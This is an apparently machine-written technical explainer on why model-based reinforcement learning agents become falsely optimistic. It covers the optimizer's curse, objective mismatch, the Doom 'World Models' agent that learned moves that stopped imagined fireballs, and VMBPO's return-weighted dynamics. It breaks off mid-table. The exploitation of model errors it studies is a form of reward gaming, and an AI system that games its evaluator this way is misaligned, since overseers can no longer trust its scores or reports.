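# Optimistic and self-serving world models: what happens when a model and a policy are trained on one objective

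## How agents plan with a learned model, and where false optimism comes from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial, error and reward. Some of these agents use a world model, a learned function that predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action. The agent can then try out plans in simulation before it acts, which reduces the need for real experience, often slow or expensive to collect. But it chooses its plan by the predicted results, which may differ from the real ones. A world model is optimistic when it overestimates the probability of favourable outcomes. It is self-serving when training causes this optimism by rewarding the model for predicting good outcomes and penalizing it too little for being wrong. An agent that plans with such a model can reject the better option and still expect to do well. Something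 similar happens in language-model agents that overrate their own work, and in people who come to believe what they would like to be true.

"World model" is a loose term that can refer to learned simulators, video generators, or systems that predict observations and actions together (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Most of the research on false optimism concerns an older and narrower kind, the dynamics model, which takes the current state and action and gives probabilities for the next state, and often a predicted reward.

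### States, policies and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, the environment pays a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

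$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected return in the real environment, $J_p(\pi)$.

The agent does not know $p$, so it has to estimate it. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop. The agent acts and stores what happened, fits a model $q(s' \mid s,a)$ to the stored transitions, uses the model to improve the policy, and repeats. The improvement step can be a fresh search over action sequences at every move or ordinary policy training on imagined episodes. Both are called planners here, and both maximise $J_q(\pi)$, the return that the model predicts. The difference $J_q(\pi) - J_p(\pi)$ is the prediction gap, which is positive when the model predicts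 a higher return than the policy actually gets.

### A gamble and a sure thing

A one-step example shows most of what can go wrong. Option A returns 1 or 3 with equal probability, so its true mean is 2. Option B returns 2.3 every time. An agent maximizing expected return should choose B.

Suppose the model predicts B correctly. The choice then depends on $q_3$, the probability that the model assigns to A's good outcome. The predicted return of A is $1 + 2q_3$, which exceeds 2.3 when $q_3$ is above 0.65, so an error of 15 percentage points is enough to reverse the choice.

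The standard way to fit a model is maximum likelihood: choose the model under which the recorded data are most probable. With plenty of records of A, about half of them show a 3, and the best fit is $q_3 = 1/2$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the same procedure as minimising the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence of the model from the truth,

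$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For a model with $q_3 = 3/4$ it comes to about 0.144, using natural logarithms. For a model that is certain of a 3 it is infinite, because that model gives probability zero to something that happens half the time.

The order of the two distributions matters. $D(q \,\|\, p)$ averages over what the model predicts instead of over what really happens. It is 0.131 for the model with $q_3 = 3/4$, and only $\log 2$, about 0.693, for the model that is certain of a 3. A large enough reward can therefore offset the penalty for ruling out the bad outcome under $D(q \,\|\, p)$, but no finite reward can under $D(p \,\|\, q)$. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) proposes a joint objective for model and policy that uses $D(q \,\|\, p)$.

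### Accurate models that plan badly

How good does the fit have to be before the agent can trust its plans? Wei and colleagues give a bound that researchers often cite to justify maximum likelihood:

$$|J_q(\pi) - J_p(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{model}}} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_{\pi}}\right).$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ bounds the model's average KL error on the states that the data-collecting policy visited, and $\epsilon_{\pi}$ bounds how far the new policy departs from that old one. The bound is sound but very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100. A model error of 0.0001 makes the first term about 140, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible gap.

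In practice, too, a low training loss doesn't reliably show that a model is good for planning. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied 1,000 learned models of cartpole (a cart that must keep a pole upright) and 2,400 of half-cheetah (a simulated running robot), and compared each model's likelihood with the reward a planner earned using it. When they measured likelihood on data from expert runs, the planner tended to earn more with more accurate models. They found no clear trend on data spread across the whole range of states. They called the underlying problem objective mismatch: the model is trained to be accurate, but people use it to get a good policy.

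Lambert and colleagues also deliberately searched for the mismatch. They took a cartpole model whose planner earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible without hurting the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. Because they searched for this bad model, and on only one small task, the result doesn't show how often normal training produces one. It does show that likelihood alone isn't enough to judge whether a model is good for planning, because likelihood adds up errors over all the data, while a plan may depend on a few moments. Weighting the training data towards the optimal trajectory helped when data were scarce, but the method requires knowing that trajectory in advance, and the agent is normally trying to find it.

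### Models that only need to be right about value

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued that fitting the full distribution is "an overkill", since the planner never uses most of it. A planner of the common kind uses the model only to compute the expected value of the next state. Their value-aware loss therefore compares that one quantity under $p$ and under $q$, and takes the worst case over all the value functions $V$ that the planner might use:

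$$\sup_{V} \left| \sum_{s'} \big(p(s' \mid s,a) - q(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, V(s') \right|.$$

*Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) gives the extreme case in which every state has the same value. This loss is then zero for any model, however large its KL divergence from the true dynamics. A small KL divergence guarantees a small value error, but the reverse is not true.

Grimm and colleagues defined this idea formally using the Bellman update, the basic step of value-based planning. The update replaces a state's value with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates for all of them. In the example, a model in which A always returns 2 is wrong, since A never returns 2, but it has the right mean, and an agent that uses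 it chooses B.

The equivalence holds only for the given set of policies and value functions. Suppose the agent owes a debt of 3 and any smaller amount is useless to it. A really has an even chance of paying the debt, but the model with a constant 2 gives it no chance. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model is left. They also prove that the maximum-likelihood model can fail to be value-equivalent even when the model class contains a model that is. In their tests on small tasks, the value-equivalent models led to better policies than the maximum-likelihood models, especially when the models had little capacity. They consider MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, a large-scale instance of the principle.

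*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual sampled losses, including MuZero's, can lead to the wrong model when the model is probabilistic. In the gamble, suppose we draw a 1 or a 3 from the model, draw a real outcome separately, and square the difference. The two draws differ half the time whatever $q_3$ is, so the average loss is always 2, and a model that always predicts 3 scores as well as the true one. The paper's correction is to subtract the variance of the model's own predictions, which is 1 for the true model and 0 for the one that always predicts 3. The corrected losses are 1 and 2, so the true model scores better. Deterministic models don't have this problem, because one that can output any number learns to output the average outcome, 2.

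Value-aware training tolerates errors about the world as long as the predicted value is right. When it works, it penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so if option A is worth 2, an estimate of 2.5 is penalised exactly as much as an estimate of 1.5. A self-serving model, by contrast, always overestimates value.

### Choosing the best of many noisy estimates

An agent can be falsely optimistic even when its model is unbiased. Suppose option A pays 1 or 3 with equal probability, and option B pays a known amount between 2 and 2.5. An agent tries A four times and uses the average as its estimate, which is correct on average. With probability 5/16, at least three of the tries pay 3, so the estimate is 2.5 or more and the agent picks A. Agents that pick A expect 2.6 on average but get 2. Agents that underestimate A pick B and get exactly what they expected, so their underestimates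 don't offset the disappointment of those that picked A.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect in decision analysis. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty options, it averages about 2. The effect is smaller when one option really is better, but it shrinks more slowly than the paper originally reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart.

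The same thing happens in reinforcement-learning algorithms without a world model. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action partly from the highest estimate in the following state. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a choice between stopping for a reward of 0 and moving to a state with many actions, each with an average reward of $-0.1$ and a standard deviation of 1. Stopping is better, but some action in the second state will nearly always appear to have a positive value. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how such overestimates spread backwards into the estimates for earlier states. The classic remedy is to keep two independent sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to evaluate it.

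### A planner that searches out the model's errors

A planner with a world model can keep generating candidate actions until one looks good. If it adds to A and B a thousand untried actions that each have a true return of 1, and the model's predictions for them have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of those predictions will be about 2.6. The agent will choose that action over B's 2.3 and receive 1. A larger search makes this worse because it turns up larger errors.

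In real systems, model errors are not independent noise, which can make them easier for a planner to find. As the planner improves the policy, it moves away from the states in the data, so $\epsilon_\pi$ in the bound grows where nobody has checked the model. Small one-step errors also compound over a long imagined episode. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. Researchers have measured this model exploitation directly, for instance in an agent that learned to play the video game Doom inside its own model of the game. New data from the exploited states can correct the model there, but the planner may then find errors elsewhere.

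### Training that pays the model for good news

The remaining source of optimism would persist even with unlimited data. It can arise when the model and the policy are trained on the same objective, which is an obvious way to fix objective mismatch. If that objective is simply the predicted return, the highest-scoring model of option A predicts a 3 with certainty. Data about the real coin can't correct this, because the objective doesn't depend on the real coin.

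Joint objectives in the literature include a charge for departing from the real dynamics, and the charge limits the distortion without removing it. For the objective of Eysenbach and colleagues, the optimal model weights every trajectory by its return:

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')\,R(\tau')},$$

where $\tau$ stands for a whole trajectory of states and actions. Applied to option A, this multiplies the even odds by 3 and by 1, which gives $q_3 = 3/4$ and a predicted return of 2.5. Option B has only one outcome, so reweighting leaves it at 2.3. An agent that took these predictions at face value would choose A, expect 2.5 and get 2. The distortion favours gambles over sure things, and it does so even when the training procedure has perfect knowledge of $p$.

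Eysenbach and colleagues score the policy on an augmented reward that includes the charge, and prove that the total is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true expected return. Whether a joint objective falls below or above the true value depends partly on Jensen's inequality, which compares applying a curved function before averaging with applying it after. The logarithm bends downwards, so the average of the logs never exceeds the log of the average. For option A, the two are 0.549 and 0.693. The exponential bends upwards, which reverses the inequality. For option A, the average of $e^R$ is 11.4, while the exponential of the average return, $e^2$, is 7.4, because the exponential gives the return of 3 far more weight than the return of 1.

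## An agent trained inside its own model of Doom, and how the gap is measured

A joint objective can make a model optimistic by rewarding it for predicting high rewards. But a model trained only to predict can also greatly overestimate how well an agent will perform. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a scenario of the video game Doom entirely inside a learned model of the game. With one setting of the model, the agent survived there for nearly the full 2,100 time steps. In the real game it lasted 193, slightly fewer than an agent that acts at random.

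### How the agent learned

In the Take Cover scenario, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player stays alive, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 consecutive games counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play, then built the agent from three components:

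- V (vision) compresses each image into 64 numbers. It learns by trying to reconstruct the image from them.
- M (memory) is the world model. It is a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. From that summary, the current 64 numbers and the action, it predicts a probability distribution for the next 64 numbers, and the probability that the agent dies.
- C (controller) chooses the action from V's numbers and M's internal state. It is a single linear layer with 1,088 weights, while V and M together have about 6 million.

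Once V and M had learned from the recordings, M could replace the game. C chose an action, M generated the next state, and this repeated until the agent died or time ran out. An evolutionary algorithm proposed 64 versions of C at a time, scored each by its average survival time over 16 of these imagined games, and used the scores to propose the next 64. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), makes clear that the real game was used only to record random play and to test the finished agent.

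Only C's training rewarded survival. M learned about death as one more thing to predict, and gained nothing by predicting it too rarely.

### The monsters that stopped firing

In early experiments the agent learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing at all during some games. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in Doom. M had seen only random play, and Ha and Schmidhuber think policies that exploit the model this way usually succeed by reaching states unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. C could also read M's whole internal state, so it could search for movements that manipulated that state directly.

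To make this harder, they adjusted the model's temperature $\tau$, which controls the randomness of each imagined step. At $\tau = 1$, the next state comes from the distribution that M learned. Lower values favour the most likely outcomes, and higher values make unlikely ones more common. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each over 100 real games. The last column below is the imagined score minus the real score, and the figures after ± appear to be standard deviations across games.

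| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | +1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | +1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random play | not reported | 210 ± 108 | |
| Best earlier agent on the public leaderboard | | 820 ± 58 | |

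The gap of 1,893 steps comes mostly from how the experimenters sampled from M, rather than from C exploiting the model. At $\tau = 0.1$ the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the agent does. "No new fireball" is presumably the most likely outcome at each step, and sampling that almost always returns the most likely outcome never produces a fireball. Any policy would therefore score close to 2,100 there.

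The row for $\tau = 1$ is better evidence about search, because M's distribution there is the one it learned. The agent scored 1,145 in the model and 868 in the game. Some of that difference may come from errors M would make under any policy. A score for random play inside the model would have helped to separate those errors from the effect of search, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't report one. The rule for dying may be another source of optimism, because an imagined game ended only when M's predicted probability of death was above 50%. They found this more stable than drawing deaths at random, but if M had spread the danger over many steps as small probabilities, the agent would never have died in the model.

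At $\tau = 1.15$ the gap changes sign, because the agent trained in a world harder than the real one and did better in the game than in the model. Its game score passed both the 750 threshold and the leaderboard's 820. It beat the agent trained at $\tau = 1$ by 224 steps, which is about three standard errors if we count only the variation between games and not between training runs. At 1.30 the model was too hard for the agent to learn much. Raising the temperature therefore works as a defence, but Ha and Schmidhuber needed scores from the real game to know which temperature was best.

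### Two ways to estimate the gap, and what they miss

The difference column is an estimate of the prediction gap, $J_q(\pi) - J_p(\pi)$. For any fixed policy, one runs $n$ episodes in the model and $m$ in the real environment, and subtracts the average returns:

$$\hat{\Delta}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i^{\text{model}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_j^{\text{real}}.$$

Starting both sets of episodes from the same states removes some of the noise. The number of real episodes usually limits how precisely the gap can be measured. If a robot succeeds half the time, 20 real trials give its success rate with a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is too large to detect a gap of 5 points.

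Many agents also learn to predict the value of each state, written $\hat V(s)$. That allows an estimate without running the model at all. One records real episodes and compares the prediction at each visited state with the discounted return $G_t$ that actually followed:

$$\hat{B} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\hat V(s_t) - G_t\right).$$

This can show where in an episode the agent overestimates its return. But $\hat V$ can be too high even if the world model is perfect, for example because its training takes the highest of several noisy estimates. A positive $\hat B$ is therefore evidence of optimism somewhere in the agent, not necessarily in the world model. Cutting episodes short also distorts $\hat B$, because rewards after the cut are missing from $G_t$.

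Both estimates are averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The Doom agent at $\tau = 1.30$ is probably an example. Its gap is only 21 steps, but the model still did not track the number of monsters correctly, and scores in the model varied about twice as much as scores in the game. The added randomness made the imagined game harder while other errors made it easier. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports the same effect in a video model of robot manipulation, which it tests against a conventional simulator. Over 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, the model's predicted success rates were too high by only 0.42 percentage points on average, but the average absolute error was 7.08 points.

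*GigaWorld-1* (2026) mainly evaluates world models by the correlation between policies' success rates in the model and in reality, which doesn't detect a constant bias. If a model adds 30 points to every policy's success rate, the correlation is still 1. Such a model can be used to choose between policies, but not to decide whether the chosen one is safe to deploy.

The gap is hardest to measure when nobody has run the policy in reality, because there is no real average to subtract. A common substitute is to check the model on held-out data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example where this check fails completely. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the historical data come from randomly assigned treatments, and fitting and evaluation use separate data. Even so, the model predicts a benefit for the treatment that looks best when its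 real benefit is zero. That treatment lies where data are sparse, so a large error there hardly affects the model's average accuracy. The example is stylised, but the paper points out that ordinary linear regression can behave similarly when there are many variables.

### The optimizer's curse with ten plans

Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value adds optimism even when no region has sparse data, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If ten plans are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the plan's true value by about 1.54 on average. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points of success, the chosen plan's success rate falls short of its estimate by nearly 8 points on average.

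*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the general result from Jensen's inequality, since taking the maximum of several numbers is a function that bends upwards.

An agent can also choose correctly and still expect too much. In Smith and Winkler's corrected table for three options, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time when the true values are one standard deviation apart. When they are two standard deviations apart, it picks the best one 92% of the time but still overestimates the value of its choice by 0.21 on average.

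The Doom experiment had this problem too. At $\tau = 1.15$ the imagined scores had a standard deviation of 546 steps, so an average over 16 games has a standard error of about 137 steps. Among 64 equally good controllers, luck alone would make the top score about 320 steps too high. Ha and Schmidhuber retested leading controllers over 1,024 imagined games, which lowers the standard error to about 17 steps. Retesting removes most of the error due to luck, but it can't remove the model's own errors because the new games come from the same model.

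When the size of the errors is known, the agent can correct for them by shrinking its estimates. If the plans' true values and the errors both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, halving every estimate removes the bias exactly. But a world model's errors are hardest to judge in unfamiliar states, a problem that ensembles and uncertainty penalties are meant to solve.

### How one error in a thousand becomes 9 points in a hundred

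How wrong can the prediction for a single policy be? The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives a limit based on the model's error at each step. It measures that error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment assign to any event. If this is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, the model knows the rewards, and they lie between 0 and 1, then

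$$|J_q(\pi) - J_p(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, and so a maximum return of 100, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 allows the predicted return to be off by up to 9.9. A wrong prediction at one step can throw the return off by at most the value of the whole future, about 99. With a 0.001 chance of this at each step, the expected error is about 0.1 per step, and this discount factor gives an effective horizon of 100 steps.

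Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that this counts some errors more than once. Once the imagined and real futures have come apart, they can't come apart again. After $t$ steps the two still share at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$ of their probability, which gives the smaller limit

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}.$$

For the same numbers, the new formula gives 9.0. The difference matters more for worse models. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ the classic formula gives 99, which is nearly useless, while the new one gives about 50. The new formula also improves on the KL bound that allowed a gap of 140 out of 100. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.0001 implies a total variation of at most 0.0071. If that holds in every state, the gap can't exceed about 41.

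Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller limit is possible, using an example with two states. A similar example shows how a model can be optimistic. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step, but with probability 0.001 it falls into a state where it earns nothing from then on. A model that leaves out this danger predicts a return of 100, but the true return is 91. Similarly, the Doom agent trained at $\tau = 0.1$ survived 193 steps on average, which corresponds to a chance of death of about 0.5% per step. Leaving out that risk made the predicted survival ten times too long.

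The lemma limits both overestimates and underestimates, but the overestimates matter only when an agent searches for a policy. Lobel and Parr show that if the agent adopts the policy that looks best in the model, its loss compared with the best possible policy is at most twice the limit, or 18 here. The limit is doubled because the agent may overrate the policy it picks and also underrate the one it should have picked.

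In practice, nobody can check the condition "in every state". *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version that needs only the average error over the states the policy visits inside the model. This version is looser, and would allow 19.8 in the same example. It can't be fully checked either, because an exploiting policy visits states in the model for which there are no real data.

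### Robot policies scored in generated video

Trials on physical robots are slow, so researchers have started to score policies in world models that generate video. The model predicts the frames that follow from a starting image and the robot's actions. A person or another AI model then judges whether the robot completed the task. In 2026, several groups compared these scores with results from physical robots.

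In two of the hardware comparisons, tasks were easier in the models than in reality. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies attempted four tasks from 20 matched starting positions each and scored slightly higher in the model than in reality. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies on three tasks, and both its own model and an earlier one made the tasks too easy. The size of that gap is very uncertain because there were only five real runs and eleven imagined ones for each policy and task.

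Rankings have been more accurate. *PlayWorld* (2026) ran each policy 20 times on a robot and 50 times in its model, and found a correlation of 0.88 between the success rates. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies in a simulated version of RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks robot policies by real trials. It used 100 hours of computing on H100 chips and closely reproduced the real ranking, and the correlation rose with the number of trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over the same 90 sessions and found the highest correlation, 0.983.

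That last figure is less informative about exploitation than it looks. The model there received each policy's recorded actions, so the policy never reacted to the generated images and mistakes in them couldn't change its actions. In *RoboWorld*, the policy used each generated frame to choose its next action, which is closer to how the Doom agent played.

Conventional simulators allow more trials, but they leave open how the results carry over to hardware. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight policies from the same 300 starts in a simulator and in its world model, where the policies reacted to the generated frames. Their success rates in the simulator ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. The world model ranked all eight correctly, and its estimates of their success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most. A comparison model was too pessimistic, underestimating the three best policies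 by 12 to 18 points. The baseline in *DreamTrue* instead erred toward optimism, showing the robot completing grasps that had failed in reality. The line fitted to its results predicts 18% success for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time.

The judge adds errors of its own. *WorldLine* (2026) had a vision-language model decide from generated videos whether each attempt succeeded. The best world model reached only 74% accuracy, but some of the errors may be the judge's. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) separates the judge's errors from the world model's by testing the judge against human ratings of the same videos, regardless of whether the videos match what happened in the simulator.

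I would expect none of these comparisons to show the worst of the problem, for a simple reason: the policies existed before the test.

Nobody had trained these policies to score well in the model that evaluated them, so the results measure the model's ordinary errors, not the errors that training a policy against the model could exploit. Even picking the policy with the best score in the model exploits its errors to some extent. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with an average size of 2.8 points, the highest-scoring of eight equally good policies will seem about 5 points better than it is, on average.

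### More search, more optimism

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens as a planner searches harder. The planner uses a latent world model, which predicts a compressed representation of the future instead of images, to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze to a goal. It starts from random action sequences and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the predicted end state closer to the goal. The model stays fixed throughout, so any growth in optimism comes from the search.

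At 720 moments in the maze, they ran the plans from the same simulator state and compared the predicted distance from the target with the real one. Ten rounds of adjustment reduced the real distance from 25.3 to 23.0, in the squared units of the model's representation. It was 22.8 after 30 rounds but had risen to 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling throughout, and the gap between the predicted and real distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

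The paper explains this by writing the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as its true cost minus the model's optimism, $C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \varepsilon(a)$. A planner can lower $C_{\text{pred}}$ by lowering the true cost or by raising $\varepsilon$. Early on, it mostly lowered the true cost. Once real improvements became hard to find, the remaining way to lower $C_{\text{pred}}$ was to raise $\varepsilon$.

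Liu and colleagues then tested whether the same model could still tell good plans from bad. At 300 states, they took eight plans from each of three sources and executed them all. The sources were the long search, recorded training data, and a separate network trained on recordings to propose actions for a given goal. A random pick would be the best of eight 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation, predicted and real | Model picks the best plan | Real distance of the model's pick | Average optimism |
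|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded data | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model's rankings were useless for plans that the search had optimised against it and moderately useful for other plans. Recorded plans were the easiest to rank but led to worse results, because they came from similar starting points regardless of the current goal.

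The planner that Liu and colleagues built on this finding lets the network propose plans and uses the world model mainly to choose between them. Over 450 maze episodes with three separately trained models, the long search reached the goal 67.6% of the time. Choosing among proposals raised that to 78.7%. Adding five short rounds of adjustment, with a penalty for straying from the proposal, raised it to 89.1% while using about a twenty-sixth of the computation. Checking proposals with the world model mattered, since following a single unchecked proposal succeeded only 44.7% of the time. More adjustment didn't help in a test on one of the models, where success was 94.7% after two rounds and 90.7% after twenty.

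## Variational model-based policy optimization: a model trained to expect success

Variational model-based policy optimization (VMBPO) rewards the model for optimism during training, unlike the Doom and maze experiments. *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization* (Chow, Ryu and colleagues, 2020) derives a single objective for the model and the policy by treating decision-making as a problem of statistical inference. The shared objective is meant to make the model learn what helps the policy.

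### Choosing actions by assuming success

The usual planner searches for actions that lead to a high return. In control as inference, the agent instead assumes that it has already succeeded and infers which actions it probably took. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives a standard account. "Success" is an imaginary event whose probability rises exponentially with the return of a trajectory $\tau$:

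$$P(\text{success} \mid \tau) \propto e^{\eta R(\tau)}.$$

The number $\eta > 0$ sets how strongly success depends on return. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each trajectory in light of the success:

$$p(\tau \mid \text{success}) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{\eta R(\tau)}.$$

In the earlier gamble, option A returns 1 or 3 with equal probability and option B always returns 2.3. If $\eta = 1$ and the probabilities are scaled so that a return of 3 always counts as success, a return of 1 counts as success 14% of the time and a return of 2.3 about 50% of the time. Overall, A succeeds 57% of the time and B 50%. An agent that picked at random and then learned that it had succeeded would infer that it had probably picked A. If it acts on that inference, it will choose A slightly more often than B, although B has the higher mean return.

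Conditioning on success also changes what the agent believes about A, since 88% of A's successes come from a return of 3. The inferred dynamics therefore change along with the actions.

None of this happens when the dynamics are deterministic, because each sequence of actions then has only one possible result. The most probable trajectory given success is then the one with the highest return. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) shows that several standard kinds of inference are equivalent to planning in this case and differ from it when the dynamics are random.

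### Why the agent ignores disasters

Over many steps, the agent works backwards from the end of the episode, as in ordinary value-based planning. Let $V(s)$ be the logarithm of the probability of success from state $s$ onward. With $\eta = 1$, Levine shows that the value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\left[e^{V(s')}\right],$$

where the ordinary Bellman update would use the plain average $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. The exponential gives the best outcomes most of the weight. Levine's explanation is that the inference treats the agent as if it could influence the dynamics, at a price that depends on how far it moves them from the truth. Such an agent would pay to remove unlikely but terrible outcomes.

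The penalty for ruling out a bad event is often very small. Suppose an action gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 100 otherwise. Its mean is −0.01, slightly worse than doing nothing, but the formula gives it a value of 0.99. If the possible loss is a million instead of 100, the mean falls to about −10,000 and the formula still gives 0.99. The penalty depends on the event's probability, here 1%, and not on how bad the event is.

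Levine's fix holds the dynamics at their true values and infers only the actions. This is a form of variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the closest member of a simpler family, in this case the distributions that keep the real dynamics. The formula then uses the plain average again. In the gamble, A is worth 2 and B is worth 2.3, and the agent picks B 57% of the time. The remaining randomness comes from an entropy term in the objective, which rewards variety in the agent's actions. This term matters less as $\eta$ grows, and at $\eta = 10$ the agent picks B 95% of the time. Without the fix, the agent picks A more than 99% of the time at $\eta = 10$.

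Some researchers use the optimism on purpose. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2023) say in *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control as Rao-Blackwellized Markovian Score Climbing* that control as inference is a workable way to build risk-sensitive controllers and balance exploration against exploitation. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) lists it as a known challenge and describes another correction, which adds an entropy term so the procedure maximises expected reward.

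### How VMBPO trains the model and the policy

VMBPO drops Levine's restriction and learns the dynamics along with the actions. It starts from the logarithm of the probability that the current policy $\pi$ succeeds. Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on this quantity, known as the evidence lower bound:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}\left[e^{\eta R}\right] \;\ge\; \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{q}[R] - D(q \,\|\, p_\pi) \;=\; \mathcal{L}(q, \pi).$$

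Here $p_\pi$ is the distribution of trajectories when $\pi$ acts in the real environment, and $q$ is a second distribution with its own policy and dynamics. The objective $\mathcal{L}$ rises with the return that $q$ predicts and falls as $q$ diverges from $p_\pi$.

Training alternates between two steps. The E-step keeps $\pi$ fixed and looks for the $q$ with the highest $\mathcal{L}$. The M-step keeps $q$ fixed and moves $\pi$ towards the policy inside it. Chow and colleagues let the dynamics in $q$ vary so that the M-step needs only data that the model generates. They contrast this with an earlier algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), which keeps the real dynamics and so needs real samples.

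The best dynamics for the E-step have a simple form. The model multiplies the true probability of each next state by the exponential of its value, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$q(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')}}{\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\left[e^{V(s')}\right]}.$$

The same formula appears in economic models of wishful thinking in people.

The agent doesn't know $p$, so the algorithm approximates this result from recorded transitions. It uses eight neural networks, and each E-step makes four updates:

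1. It fits the model to the recorded transitions by maximum likelihood, but gives more weight to those that turned out better than the current value estimates predicted.
2. It trains another network to estimate $\log(q/p)$ by comparing the model's next states with the recorded ones.
3. It trains the value functions on generated transitions, and subtracts that estimate as a charge for unrealistic predictions.
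4. It shifts the policy in $q$ towards actions with high values.

In the gamble, the first update gives every recorded 3 a weight of 1.76 and every recorded 1 a weight of 0.24. More data would make these weights more precise but not bring them closer to 1.

### The gamble at four values of $\eta$

The table shows what the best model predicts for option A. The fourth column is A's share of the objective, divided by $\eta$ to put it on the same scale as the return. Option B stays at 2.3.

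| $\eta$ | Probability of the good outcome | Predicted return of A | Objective for A, divided by $\eta$ | Favoured option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
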